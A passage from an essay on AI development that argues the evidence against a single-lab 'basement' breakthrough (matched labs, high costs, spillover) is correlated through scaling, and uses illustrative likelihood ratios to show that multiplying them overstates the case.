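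The narrow gaps, the spread of methods between labs and the enormous costs may all have much the same cause, so counting them as three separate pieces of evidence against the basement story may overstate the case for distributed progress. Labs found that a fairly simple design keeps improving as they spend more on it. In 2022 Christiano described many labs with "roughly-equally-good approaches", none of them far ahead of the basic formula. He thought most of the variation came from how much money each was willing to bet.

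If that is how AI works, training becomes so expensive that only a few companies can afford it. They use similar designs, so one lab's improvements tend to work for the others. If they also spend similar amounts, their models will be similar even without copying.

The table shows, again with illustrative figures, how much this can matter. Each ratio compares distributed progress with the strict basement version.

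| Observation | Ratio if taken alone | Ratio once the rows above are known |
|---|---|---|
| Closely matched labs | 7 | 7 |
| Enormous capital costs | 5 | 1.5 |
| Strong spillover | 4 | 1.2 |
| All three multiplied | 140 | About 13 |

The ratios in the last column are smaller because the first observation makes the others less surprising. Suppose the strict version is true, but the labs are closely matched anyway. Progress so far has then probably depended on scale, so we would also expect high costs. Multiplying 7, 5 and 4 would count the importance of scale three times and make fairly good evidence seem nearly conclusive.

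The same applies to 1a3orn's scoring. 1a3orn clearly favors Hanson on three questions, which concern sharing knowledge, spreading improvements and the importance of computing power. A common design explains most of the first two, and so many labs adopted that design because it makes good use of more computing power. Hanson's lead is therefore weaker evidence than three independent successes would be, although expecting a common design was impressive in 2008, when researchers were pursuing so many different ones.

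Comparing labs with very different budgets is more useful for separating these causes. DeepSeek came close to GPT-5 with far less training computation, while xAI used far more than OpenAI for a model that scored lower. Similar spending can't explain either result. DeepSeek's result probably owes a good deal to shared methods, so it gives Hanson's claim about spillover some support of its own.
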